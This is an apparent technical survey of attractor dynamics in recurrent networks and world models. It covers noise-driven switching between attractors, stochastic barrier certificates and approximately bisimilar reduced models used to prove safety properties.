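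The second response can survive crossing the bifurcation, as the alternating example shows. But random inputs eventually contain long runs of the same sign. If b is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability at each step, a run of ten equal values occurs after about 1,000 steps on average. A rollout of 16 steps is very unlikely to contain one, so tests on short rollouts could make the network's memory look more reliable than it is.

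The boundary between basins also moves with the input. Ceni and colleagues proved that a two-unit network with two randomly chosen inputs has a stable response on each side of such a boundary for every input sequence. They then started two simulations 10⁻¹¹ apart, on opposite sides of the boundary. The trajectories were practically identical for about 230 steps before they separated towards different responses. A fixed-point search under either input alone would find a saddle, but not this moving boundary.

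They found similar behaviour in a trained network of 500 units, which had to relay one of two continuously varying signals depending on an earlier pulse. When they turned off the pulses and ran the network from 100 random states, every run converged to one of two moving responses. Each response looked complicated but hardly depended on where in its basin the run began.

If the input returns to zero between brief pulses, ordinary fixed points are enough to describe the network. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, represent such a network as a graph. Each node is a stable fixed point, and each arrow is a jump that an input pulse can trigger. They trained a network to store two bits, so there are four memories and five possible inputs (no pulse, or a pulse that sets one of the bits to +1 or −1). Their algorithm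 extracts the graph from a recorded trajectory and estimates how strong a disturbance must be to cause each jump. The analysis helped explain errors and sensitivity to noise.

The nodes can also be oscillations. Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms after a pulse, and the networks kept oscillating after the input returned to zero. Part of the switch was a shift in average activity that moved the network close to a different unstable fixed point.

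Such a graph resembles an abstraction with one abstract state per attractor. It is sound only if it includes every transition that can occur, and one trajectory may not contain them all. It also requires the network to have time to settle between pulses, which a world model usually lacks.

### Moving fixed points in trained networks

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, studied a 512-unit network that steered an agent through a square arena. The network's inputs included the agent's last action, which was always one of four moves, so the agent never stood still. To look for attractors, they recorded the network's states during movement, then continued running it from those states with the average of all four actions as its input.

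In networks that had learned to report position, this procedure revealed slow points arranged roughly in planes, with position varying smoothly along them. In networks that had learned to remember the last wall they touched, it revealed four separate points, one for each wall. Running the network for longer did not always help. After about 25 steps, the states in a position network began to lose information about where the agent had been, and Xu and Barak concluded that the network was moving towards irrelevant fixed points.

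The average action is also an input that the agent never produces. In the one-unit network, the actions 0.8 and −0.8 average to 0, and the network has two attractors at that input. It also has two stable responses when the actions alternate at every step, but not when each action lasts ten steps. Averaging is therefore most useful when actions change quickly compared with the state, and it can mislead when an agent repeats the same action for a while.

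In the Continuous Thought Machine, the image classifier that Hannagan analysed, the changing input comes from the network's own memory. With the memory frozen, the search converged to a fixed point for 3,055 of 3,072 combinations of image and step, and all of these fixed points were attracting. Another 3,456 runs, started from random states and from states recorded on other images, found no second basin. During normal operation, though, the state was on average 41.4 away from the current step's fixed point, compared with 5.9 from the previous step's.

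A short calculation reproduces these distances. Suppose one step reduces the distance to the current fixed point by a factor r, and the fixed point then moves on by d in roughly the same direction each time. The distance to the new fixed point settles at

d/(1 − r)

Hannagan measured typical values of r = 0.11 and d = 37, which put the state about 41.6 from the current fixed point and 4.6 from the previous one. The one-step delay therefore results mostly from strong contraction. With r = 0.999, the state would trail by about 1,000 times the movement per step, so a network with long memory could stay far from the current fixed point throughout a rollout. The results come from one trained classifier, which does not receive actions or predict an environment.

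A network can also reach a stable state and still make a wrong prediction. In *Flow Reasoning Models*, Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to solve puzzles by feeding each proposed solution back in as an input and improving it. The ordinary version solved 32.6% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. When it ran for longer, its successive answers changed less and less, but their average error against the correct solutions grew. The size of the last change predicted whether an answer was right no better than chance.

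Helbling and colleagues trace this to a difference between training and use. In training, the network learned to improve answers it had produced in a single pass from a partly correct starting point, but in use it received the results of its own repeated revisions. Training on states from these repeated revisions raised the success rate to 99.2%, and the size of the last change then separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. They add that convergence still does not formally guarantee correctness. A recurrent world model can have the same mismatch, because real observations correct its state during training but not during a rollout. Li and colleagues try to reduce this mismatch by also training their model on multi-step rollouts.

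### Attractor-like behaviour in Dreamer-type world models

The closest evidence about recurrent world models comes from Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*. They trained models based on the recurrent state-space model on four simulated control tasks. One task was to swing up a pole on a cart, and the other three were to make different bodies run or hop. They used five random seeds per task and tested versions with continuous and discrete random states. In each 50-step rollout, the trained policy chose actions from the model's predicted states.

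Berger and colleagues tested whether a model's uncertainty can be used to detect when a rollout has gone wrong. They measured uncertainty by training five extra networks to predict the model's next state and calculating how much the predictions disagreed. For each task and seed, they selected ten starting states with low disagreement, which they treated as familiar, and ten with high disagreement, treated as unfamiliar. They decoded the predicted body positions and compared them with those from a simulator that carried out the same actions from the corresponding real state.

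The error in body position grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Uncertainty stayed low in rollouts from familiar states. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but quickly fell to the same level. In a separate test with 1,000 random starting states per trained model, the rollouts predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. The reward predictions were accurate when real observations corrected the state before each prediction.

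Berger and colleagues propose that this pattern comes from an attractor in the model, which pulls unusual states towards regions that were common in training, where the five networks agree and rewards tend to be high. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the best run for each task. They projected the run's states onto the two directions of greatest variation and drew arrows for the average movement in each part of the plane. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main flow of arrows. They did not compute fixed points or Jacobians, and they describe the result as observational.

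The picture has other possible explanations. The deterministic part of the state alone has 200 dimensions, so trajectories that meet in the plane may be far apart in the other dimensions. The policy may also cause some of the convergence, since a policy that runs well should bring a real body back to its usual gait too. In the comparison with the simulator, the policy chose its actions for the imagined body, and the simulator replayed them without letting the policy react to the real one. A small early error could therefore make the real body fall while the imagined one kept running. This would increase both the position error and the gap in reward, even if the model had no attractor.

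The main finding about uncertainty does not depend on the attractor explanation. Low disagreement among the five networks shows that a state resembles their training data, but not that the rollout reached it correctly. A safety monitor that stops rollouts only when disagreement is high would miss many of the errors that Berger and colleagues measured.

No published study appears to have computed the fixed points of a trained recurrent world model. A direct test of the attractor explanation could combine the model and the policy into one map, with the policy's action and the most likely random state both calculated from h:

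h' = f(h, z(h), a(h))

Here z(h) is the most likely random state and a(h) is the action that the policy chooses for it. This map has no outside input, so the usual search methods apply wherever it is differentiable. For running tasks, the search should include cycles, because a steady gait repeats a series of states. The Jacobian of a complete cycle would show whether it attracts nearby states, and runs with a different policy or a fixed series of actions would help show whether the attraction comes from the model. The result would hold only for that policy and without the model's randomness. A proof for every policy would need to cover every possible sequence of actions.

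## Noise-driven transitions between attractors

Many world models sample part of their state at every step, and this changes what stability means. The earlier proof with the three-state abstraction of the one-unit network showed that a stored bit never flips if the noise is at most 0.05 per step. No such proof is possible for Gaussian noise, because it has no largest value. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) states that an attracting fixed point does not remain attracting once there is noise, because a trajectory always has some chance of being pushed away. The useful quantity is then the probability that the trajectory leaves within a given number of steps.

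### The cost of a path

The standard theory of such escapes goes back to Venttsel' and Freidlin (usually written Freidlin and Wentzell in English), whose *On small random perturbations of dynamical systems* (1970) covers continuous time. Kifer extended the theory to discrete steps in *A Discrete-Time Version of the Wentzell-Friedlin Theory* (1990).

Add a Gaussian shock ξ with standard deviation σ to the one-unit network at every step:

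h' = tanh(2h) + ξ

The probability density of a shock is proportional to exp(−ξ²/2σ²). The shocks are independent, so their probabilities multiply and their exponents add. The probability of following a particular path is therefore proportional to exp(−W/σ²), where

W = ½ (ξ₁² + ξ₂² + …)

is the cost of the path. Steps that follow the network's own motion need no shock and cost nothing. When σ is small, the cheapest way out is so much more probable than the others that it determines how often the network escapes.

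To lose a bit stored at +0.9575, the unit has to reach the unstable point at 0. One way to get there takes three shocks:

| From | Next state without noise | Actual next state | Shock | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9575 | 0.9575 | 0.4 | −0.557 | 0.155 |
| 0.4 | 0.664 | 0.15 | −0.514 | 0.132 |
| 0.15 | 0.291 | 0 | −0.291 | 0.042 |

The total action (half the sum of the squared shocks) is about 0.33, compared with 0.46 for a single jump from 0.9575 to 0. The action of any path is an upper bound on the minimum. In *Trace formula for activated escape in noisy maps*, Demaeyer and Gaspard (2013) show that along the minimum-action path in a one-dimensional map, each shock equals the next one multiplied by the slope of the map at the state between them. In the one-unit network, the shocks therefore grow about sixfold per step near the attractor and halve near the unstable point. Solving this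 condition numerically gives a path through about 0.92, 0.76, 0.36, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04, with an action of about 0.31.

### Waiting times

The mean escape time grows like exp(W/σ²), where W is now the minimum action over escape paths. The path with action 0.33 gives about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps at σ = 0.1 and 3,800 at σ = 0.2. The minimum action, 0.31, gives about 3 × 10¹³ and 2,300 steps.

These figures omit a factor in front of the exponential, which the basic theory does not supply. Demaeyer and Gaspard calculate it for one-dimensional maps and compare their formula with simulations of two maps. They estimate relative errors of 4% to 5% in the exponent and about 25% in the factor. For the one-unit network with noise of 0.2, calculating the switching rate directly from the transition probabilities on a grid of states gives a mean wait of about 14,000 steps, six times the estimate from the exponential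 alone.

If the mean wait before a switch is T steps, the probability of a switch within n steps is about 1 − exp(−n/T). At a noise level of 0.2, the probability is about 0.1% for a 16-step rollout and 7% for a thousand steps.

Waiting times are very sensitive to errors in the cost and the noise level. *First-order convergence of finite-difference approximations to the minimum action* (2026) points out that errors in the cost affect transition probabilities exponentially. At a noise level of 0.1, the difference between the two costs above changes the waiting time by a factor of about eight. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.11 shortens the wait about 200-fold.

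### Where transitions cross the boundary

In higher dimensions, the path that requires the least noise usually crosses the basin boundary at a saddle. Once a state is on the boundary, the network's own dynamics can carry it to a saddle without further noise. From there, an arbitrarily small perturbation is enough to send it to the other attractor. A complete list of saddles would therefore show where to look for escape routes.

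Transitions can still avoid the saddle. *Saddle avoidance of noise-induced transitions in multiscale systems* (Börner, Deeley and colleagues, 2023) simulated a two-variable model of a spiking neuron with two stable states, and collected 100 transitions at each of four settings of the variables' relative speed. The noise was so weak that the mean wait for a transition was about 100,000 times as long as the transition itself. At the two settings where one variable was much faster than the other, the transitions crossed the boundary well away from the saddle. This tends to happen when the saddle attracts more weakly than it repels. The waiting times still grew exponentially as the theory predicts, so the saddle correctly predicted how they grew even though the transitions crossed elsewhere. A monitor that checked only for states near the saddle would have missed these transitions.

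The escape route may also involve unstable chaotic sets, which a fixed-point search does not look for. *Enhancement of Noise-induced Escape through the Existence of a Chaotic Saddle* describes noisy maps in which such a set makes it easier to escape from a stable fixed point.

### A Markov chain over attractors

If the network settles into an attractor quickly and switches between attractors rarely, its state stops depending on where in the basin it started long before it leaves. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, explains that its long-term behaviour then reduces to a Markov chain with one state per attractor, where the next state depends only on the present one. The probability of moving from attractor i to attractor j is roughly exp(−Vᵢⱼ/σ²), where Vᵢⱼ is the minimum action over paths from i to j.

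For the one-unit network with b = 0, the chain has two states and the same switching probability p in both directions. The probability that the unit still holds the correct bit after n steps is

½ [1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ]

With p = 1/14,000, this is 93% after 1,000 steps and 62% after 10,000.

A small constant input can make one memory far more common than the other. An input of b = 0.01 raises the barrier to leaving the positive attractor by about 0.009 and lowers the barrier to leaving the negative one by about the same amount. At a noise level of 0.2, the unit then spends about 1.5 times as long near the positive attractor as near the negative one. At a noise level of 0.1, the ratio is between five and six.

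The eigenvalues at the fixed points do not determine how much time a noisy system spends near each attractor. Yan describes a model of a consumer and its food supply with two stable states. Small disturbances decay about twice as fast at the second state as at the first, yet in a long simulation the system spent over 64% of its time near the first. With three or more attractors, the system may not spend the most time near the attractor that is hardest to leave, because that attractor may also be hard to reach. To rank the attractors, Yan calculates a value Wᵢ for each attractor i. This calculation considers every set of transitions in which each other attractor has exactly one outgoing transition and following the transitions always leads to i. Wᵢ is the smallest total action among these sets, where the action of a transition measures how hard it is for noise to cause it. The share of time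 spent near attractor i is roughly proportional to exp(−Wᵢ/σ²).

The chain is accurate for the one-unit network at these noise levels, because each step cuts the distance to the attractor about sixfold and a switch takes thousands of steps. It is less reliable for a network with an eigenvalue of 0.999, which settles so slowly that noise may push it out of a basin before it settles. A perfect line attractor has no barriers between its states, so noise of 0.01 per step along the line typically moves the stored value by about 0.3 in 1,000 steps.

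### Neural data and world models

Neuroscientists study such switching because brain activity often stays in one pattern for a while and then changes abruptly, a behavior called metastability. *Neural Fields and Noise-Induced Patterns in Neurons on Large Disordered Networks* (2024) lists several possible examples, including shifts between active and quiet states and binocular rivalry, where perception alternates between the images shown to the two eyes. It describes the importance of noise in these transitions as a widely held conjecture. For large, sparsely connected networks, the paper proves that the path costs are the same as if every connection had its average strength. It also shows that strong enough noise can destabilize a uniform state that is stable without noise, in which case the noiseless network's attractors are the wrong states to use in a Markov chain.

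Estimating switching rates from recordings requires a fitted network with the right amount of noise as well as the right attractors. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* tested noise recovery by fitting new networks to data generated from networks with known noise. The fitting method, which represents the possible hidden states with a set of samples, recovered noise levels close to the true ones, but failed when it used too few samples or drew them without using the current observation. Waiting times depend strongly on the noise, so such a failure would matter a great deal when estimating them.

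Berger and colleagues observed rollouts of Dreamer-type models drifting into attractor-like regions, but this drift does not show how often rollouts leave them. The simplest way to measure that is to count switches over many rollouts. Their test used 50-step rollouts from 1,000 starting states, for a total of 50,000 steps per trained model. If a set of that size contained no switches, and the switching rate were constant, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 6 per 100,000 steps. This bound would apply only to the test's policy and distribution of starting states.

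### Discrete codes and state-dependent noise

The theory describes what happens as one noise parameter shrinks to zero. It can also apply to discrete jumps if they shrink too. Yan's example is a magnet of N spins, in which flipping one spin changes the average by 2/N. As N grows, the jumps become smaller and the waiting time grows exponentially with N.

A world model with discrete codes has no such parameter. Its number of codes is fixed, and changing one code may move the state a long way. Suppose one code gives the one-unit network a pulse of −3, which is enough to flip a positive bit, and the model samples this code with probability 1/6,400, about the lowest probability a code can have in the 200-million-parameter DreamerV3. The bit then survives for 6,400 steps on average. The variance of these pulses is only about 0.0014, and for Gaussian pulses with the same variance, the theory would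 predict a wait of more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. So when the noise is categorical, the variance alone is almost useless for predicting how long a memory lasts.

Gaussian random states cause different problems. In the recurrent state-space model, a network predicts their variance from the current state. Small-noise theory allows the variance to differ between states, dividing each squared shock by the local variance, but it requires a single small factor that scales all the noise. A trained model's noise level is fixed in each state and may not be small. If the predicted variance is large in some region, the minimum-action path may detour through it, where small-noise estimates are least reliable.

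The noise also enters through z, so it may push h in only some directions at each step. Börner and colleagues use a version of the theory that assumes noise in every direction. Kifer's approach covers some cases without this assumption.

### Bounds a proof can use

Even where the theory applies, it gives only a limit as σ approaches zero. It does not bound the escape probability at any particular noise level, so it is not enough for a safety proof.

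One way to bound the chance of a transition is to consider the worst case over a single step. From any state above 0.441, the one-unit network's next state is at least 0.707 before noise. With noise of 0.1, the chance of falling below 0.441 in one step is at most 0.4%. From any starting state above 0.441, the network therefore stays above it for 16 steps with probability at least 0.996¹⁶, or about 94%.

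A stochastic barrier certificate is more general. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, use a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- B is at most η at every starting state.
- From any safe state, the average value of B after one step is at most its present value plus β.

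The average of B starts at no more than η and rises by at most β per step. Since B is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe, a small average makes unsafe outcomes unlikely. The probability of staying safe for N steps is therefore at least 1 − (η + βN), whether or not the noise is small.

In the one-unit network, the unsafe states are those at or below 0, and the network starts at the attractor. The function B = (1 − h/0.9575)² meets the conditions with η = 0 and β = σ²/0.917, because the unit's motion brings every positive state closer to the attractor and only the noise raises the average of B. At noise of 0.1, the guaranteed probability of staying positive for 16 steps is 83%. At noise of 0.2, it is 30%, while the true probability is above 99.8%. The guarantee at noise of 0.1 falls to zero after 92 steps, although the mean wait for a transition is many trillions of steps.

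Mazouz and colleagues search for polynomial certificates for trained feedforward networks with Gaussian noise. They divide the safe set into regions, bound the network between two linear functions in each, and solve a convex optimization problem. For a pendulum with two state variables and one hidden layer, they prove a safety probability of at least 99.5%. With five hidden layers, the best bound is 49%. For a cart and pole with four variables, quadrupling the number of regions raises the bound from 38% to 60%, but the computation takes 225 minutes instead of 18. For a robot with five variables, the bound is zero even with 1,728 regions. A low bound does not mean that the system is unsafe, only that this certificate could not prove otherwise. (The published values of β and η match these bounds for N = 1. If β is the increase per step, the bounds cover only one step.)

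Much of the looseness in the bound comes from using the same B and β at every step, because β has to cover the worst safe state even if the system almost never visits it. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) uses a different function for each number of steps remaining, with its own β. If each function equals the exact probability of becoming unsafe in the remaining steps, every β is zero and the bound is exact. An approximation to that probability gives a valid but weaker bound. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) shows that the usual conditions are also stricter than necessary at unsafe states, and proposes weaker conditions that give tighter bounds.

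Barrier certificates suit discrete codes better than the small-noise theory does, because the average of the barrier function B over the codes is a finite sum. With k separate choices among 64 codes, though, the sum has 64ᵏ terms unless the form of B allows the sum to be split up. The largest system Mazouz and colleagues tested in 2022 had six state variables, far fewer than the recurrent state of any DreamerV3 model has.

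## Proving that a reduced model tracks the network

A barrier certificate proves one safety property of a network directly. A sound abstraction takes more work, but it can support proofs of many properties because each can be checked on a simpler, reduced model. The abstraction requires a proof that whenever the network moves to a new state, the reduced model can move to a state close to it.

### Simulation and bisimulation

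Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, define closeness for systems of any kind that have states, labelled moves and an observation for each state. In a world model, the label could be the action together with the sampled random state, and the observation could be the output of the readout. A relation pairs states h of the network with states y of the reduced model. It is a simulation if every pair meets two conditions:

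- h and y give the same observation.
- Whenever the network can move from h to h' under some label, the model can move from y to some y' under the same label, and h' and y' are again a pair.

Every starting state of the network must also be paired with a starting state of the model. A bisimulation adds the reverse of the second condition, so the network must also be able to match every move of the model.

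Exact relations rarely help with a nonlinear network, because the outputs of a tanh unit and a linear model differ almost everywhere. An approximate simulation or bisimulation allows the observations of related states to differ by up to a fixed distance δ. If two systems are approximately bisimilar, every trajectory of one has a matching trajectory of the other, and their observations stay within δ for as long as the systems run.

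Approximate simulation is enough for a safety proof. If the network can reach an unsafe observation, the model can reach an observation within δ of it. So we enlarge the unsafe set by δ on all sides and check that the model never enters the enlarged set. Any behaviour the model has that the network lacks can only cause a false alarm.

The two-sided relation is useful when the check fails. If the model reaches a point more than δ inside the original unsafe set, the network is unsafe too. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Order-Reduction Abstractions for Safety Verification of High-Dimensional Linear Systems*, use a second test of this kind to prove that a system is unsafe. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, give another reason for using a two-sided relation. With a one-sided relation, failing to find a controller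 for the model does not show whether the original system has one.

### The tracking bound

Let F be the network's update map and L the model's. Suppose that in some region F multiplies the distance between any two states by at most ρ < 1, and that L differs from F by at most ε. After one step, the distance between network and model satisfies

|F(h) − L(y)| ≤ |F(h) − F(y)| + |F(y) − L(y)| ≤ ρ|h − y| + ε

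If both start at the same state, the distance after n steps is at most ε(1 + ρ + … + ρⁿ⁻¹), which never exceeds

ε/(1 − ρ)

The bound holds for as long as both stay in the region.

In the one-unit network with b = 0, Taylor's theorem limits the one-step error of the linear model at the attractor to 0.0013 on the interval [0.9, 1], where the slope is at most 0.21. The model therefore stays within 0.0013/0.79, or about 0.0016, of the network forever. The bound also holds if the same noise of at most 0.035 per step disturbs both, because neither can then leave the interval.

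Suppose the noise is at most 0.03, the unit starts at the attractor, and every state at or below 0.915 is unsafe. The linear model can fall as low as 0.9575 − 0.03/(1 − 0.166), or 0.9215. Enlarging the unsafe set by the tracking bound of 0.0016 moves its end to 0.9166, which is still below the model's lowest point, so the network is safe. If the unsafe set ends at 0.92 instead, the enlarged set ends at 0.9216, just above the model's lowest point, and the check is inconclusive. The network is still safe, since it never falls below about 0.921, and a sharper error bound proves it. The true one-step error on the interval is at most 0.00113, which reduces the tracking bound to 0.0014 and moves the end of the enlarged set to 0.9214, below the model's lowest point.

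The bound is much weaker for a network with long memory. If ρ = 0.999, the bound is 1,000 times the one-step error, so a one-step error of 0.0013 could grow to 1.3. Over a 16-step rollout, the error could grow to only about 0.02.

Contraction also makes finite models possible. Pola and colleagues prove that if all trajectories under the same input converge and the state space is bounded, a finite approximately bisimilar model exists for any precision. They place a grid over the states and round each next state to a grid point. On [0.9, 1], a grid of seven points spaced 0.0158 apart achieves a precision of 0.01, because rounding adds an error of at most 0.0079 and the previous error shrinks to at most 0.0021.

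A network that stores a bit in two attractors doesn't meet this condition over its whole state space. *Approximately symbolic models for a class of continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2019) calls the condition restrictive and constructs one-sided models under weaker conditions.

### Errors near an unstable point

Near the one-unit network's unstable point, each step doubles the existing error and adds a new one. With a one-step error of 0.001, the bound on the accumulated error after n steps is 0.001(2ⁿ − 1). After ten steps, the bound exceeds 1, the distance from the unstable point to either end of the state range.

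Although the bound is a worst case, a model with a small one-step error can still end up far from the network. The model y' = tanh(2y) − 0.001 is never more than 0.001 from the network after one step from the same state, but its unstable fixed point is near 0.001, while the network's is at 0. If both start at 0.0005, the network goes to its positive attractor and the model to its negative one, and they end up about 1.9 apart. A smaller one-step error narrows the range of starting states where this can happen but doesn't eliminate it.

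One remedy is to prove safety only for a limited number of steps, since the bound is only 0.031 after five steps. If a rollout stayed near the unstable point for all 16 steps, keeping the error below 0.1 would require a one-step error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Most trajectories leave the unstable point sooner. From a start at 0.1, a small initial error grows to at most about 3.9 times its size over three steps and then shrinks. A bound calculated along each set of trajectories can therefore be much tighter than one that assumes the worst growth rate at every step.

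The other remedy is to let the reduced model take either branch. The model y' = tanh(2y) + d, with d anywhere between −0.001 and 0.001, can go from 0.0005 to either attractor. One of its possible paths always matches the network, so it simulates the network. The network can't match a path to the other attractor, so the relation is not a bisimulation with a small δ. A safety proof remains valid, but it has to cover both outcomes.

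### Building the model from linear pieces

These ideas give a procedure for turning a list of fixed points into a sound abstraction:

1. Linearize the network at each fixed or slow point, keeping the constant drift at the slow points.
2. Choose a region around each point and prove a bound on the linear model's one-step error there.
3. Add linear models at other states until the regions cover every state that the proof has to consider.
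4. In each region, let the model's next state be the linear prediction plus any disturbance up to the error bound.
5. Where regions overlap, allow the model to use any of their rules.

Every step of the network then matches a possible step of the model, because the difference between the network and the linear prediction is an allowed disturbance. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes this as an alternative to enlarging the unsafe set, since the model already includes the error.

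For the one-unit network with b = 0 and a one-step error of at most 0.01, six linear models cover the states from 0 to 1:

| Linearized at | Slope | Range covered | Network's step there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unstable point) | 2 | 0 to 0.155 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.155 to 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 1.12 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
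| 0.9575 (attractor) | 0.166 | 0.80 to 1 | 0 |

By symmetry, 11 pieces cover the whole range from −1 to 1. The three at fixed points cover only about 36% of it. The other eight are at states where the unit moves quickly, so a search for slow points would not find them.

The 11-piece model proves that every state above 0.01 ends up within 0.012 of the positive attractor. It does not determine which attractor states between −0.01 and 0.01 approach, so it locates the basin boundary, which is exactly at zero, only to within that range.

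### Reducing the number of variables

The pieces simplify the update rule but leave the number of state variables unchanged. Dropping variables requires a bound on their effect. Suppose a second unit g feeds into the first:

h' = tanh(2h + g)

g' = 0.5g + w, with |w| ≤ 0.01

If g starts at zero, it never exceeds 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in size, and it changes the next h by at most 0.02. We can therefore drop g and treat its effect as noise of up to 0.02. The earlier three-state abstraction allows noise of up to 0.05, so it also proves that the bit is safe in this two-unit network. If g decayed with an eigenvalue of 0.999 instead of 0.5, its bound would be 10, which is too large for this proof to work. The reduced model therefore has to keep the network's slow directions.

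Much larger reductions are possible in linear systems. Girard and Pappas tested a 100-variable system with six unstable directions. Calculating its reachable states took 51 seconds. A six-variable model took less than a second, but its error was too large to prove the system safe. A ten-variable model proved it safe in about four seconds. Both times for the reduced models include calculating the error bounds. Girard and Pappas point out that a system with a larger safety margin allows a coarser model.

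Tran and colleagues reduced linear systems with about 1,000 variables to models with tens. They explain that ordinary model reduction is not enough for a proof because it usually assumes that the system starts at zero, and it may not have a guaranteed error bound. Their bound adds the error caused by the starting state to the error caused by the inputs.

Reductions like these could apply to world models with linear recurrences. But in a rollout, an error in the reduced state also changes the next action and the next random state, so the proof would have to cover the complete loop, including the nonlinear layers.

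### Proofs for neural networks

Most work on reducing neural networks with guarantees concerns feedforward networks. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) shows that two neurons in a layer can be merged without changing the output if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of merged neurons in the previous layer. For example, weights of 1 and 3 from a group are equivalent to weights of 2 and 2. Few networks have many such neurons, so Prabhakar also allows small differences and bounds the resulting change in the output. In a recurrent network, the hidden state is both input and output, so exact merging would be valid only for states in which the merged units already have equal values.

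In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) compressed networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They merged each original network with its compressed version into one network that computes the difference between their outputs, then bounded that difference. They enlarged the unsafe set by the bound and checked one safety property on 27 compressed networks.

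Checking the compressed networks proved 18 of the 27 originals safe and left nine uncertain, of which six were safe and three unsafe. The checks took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the originals. But the uncertain cases included most of the slowest ones, and rechecking them on the original networks takes 1,792 seconds, so the total time falls by only about 19%.

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use a network as the reduced model instead of the original. They start from known differential equations and train a small ReLU network N to approximate the velocity f. An SMT solver then searches the whole region for a state where the error exceeds ε. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and repeat. Once no such state exists, every trajectory of the original system in that region is also a trajectory of

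dx/dt = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε

Because N is piecewise linear, existing software can calculate the reachable states. Abate and colleagues compared this approach with Flow*, an established tool that works on the original equations. The neural abstraction succeeded on all six test systems. Flow* failed on four of them but was faster on the other two (1.3 seconds against 215 on one of them).

Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate (2023), in *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction*, also reduced a trained dynamical network, a neural differential equation with two state variables and three hidden layers of tanh units. Its training data came from another system. Training and certifying a piecewise-linear abstraction with four to seven pieces, then computing its reachable states over one second of simulated time, took about 18 seconds. Flow* took 205 seconds on the original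 network. This is the closest of these tests to a reduced recurrent network, though a recurrent world model has far more variables and receives changing actions.

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, replace the SMT solver for nonlinear equations with local linear models. They divide the region into boxes, linearize the original system at the centre of each box and bound the remainder. A neural-network verifier then checks whether the approximating network stays within the allowed error. If the remainder is too large or the verifier finds a false counterexample, they split the box. This resembles the procedure for the one-unit network, but the boxes depend on where the linear models are inaccurate rather than where the system slows down.

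One test used a discrete-time network that predicts the next 50 states of a system. The network's average squared error was 0.002, but the method found 29 counterexamples in which the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. The method still certified 99.03% of the region, where a proof could use the network. Another test compared two trained feedforward networks that approximate the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables. The check covered 3.5 million boxes and proved a bound of 0.6 on the difference between the networks' outputs. Because errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, this bound would not guarantee that long trajectories of the two networks stay close together.

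| Source | Original system | Reduced model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Shao | 27 feedforward networks, each with 5 inputs and 300 hidden units | 20 hidden units each | 13 s for all 27, with 18 proved safe |
| Abate and colleagues | known equations, 1 to 3 variables | 6 to 32 linear pieces | 19 to 308 s |
| Edwards and colleagues | known equations, 6 variables | 11 to 25 linear pieces | 426 s on average |
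| Edwards and colleagues | trained neural differential equation, 2 variables | 4 to 7 linear pieces | 18 s |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | known equations, 7 variables | ReLU network with 192 hidden units | 95 s |
| Mathiesen and colleagues | trained feedforward network, 3 variables and 5,120 hidden units | 640 hidden units | 89 h 13 min |

The times are not directly comparable because those for Abate and colleagues and for Edwards and colleagues include building the abstraction and calculating reachable states, while those for Mathiesen and colleagues cover only the error check.

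Verification of trained recurrent networks has mostly been limited to checking whether small changes to one input sequence can change the output. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) report that approximation errors pass through the recurrent connections and accumulate over time. They reduce these errors by splitting the ranges of hidden units at the time steps that matter most for the result. This tightens the bounds but takes longer, and it doesn't produce a smaller model. No published study appears to have proved that a reduced model built from a trained recurrent network's fixed points simulates that network.

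### The case for and against fixed-point reductions

The main argument for starting from fixed points is that the proof doesn't depend on the search. If the regions cover the state space and every error bound is correct, a missed attractor cannot make the abstraction unsound, because the attractor still lies in one of the regions and the reduced model must allow the network to stay near it. An unreliable numerical search can therefore propose the model, and a separate program can check it. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) similarly divide proofs about feedforward networks into a proof that the abstract network has the required property and a proof that the abstraction is sound for the original network.

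Fixed points also show which kind of model suits each region. Around an attractor, contraction can keep a linear model accurate indefinitely. Around a saddle, the model must allow more than one branch. People can understand the role of each resulting piece, which fits Dalrymple and colleagues' goal of world models that people can audit. The reduced model may also be much smaller than the network if the safety property concerns only a few outputs, because approximate simulation compares observed outputs rather than whole hidden states.

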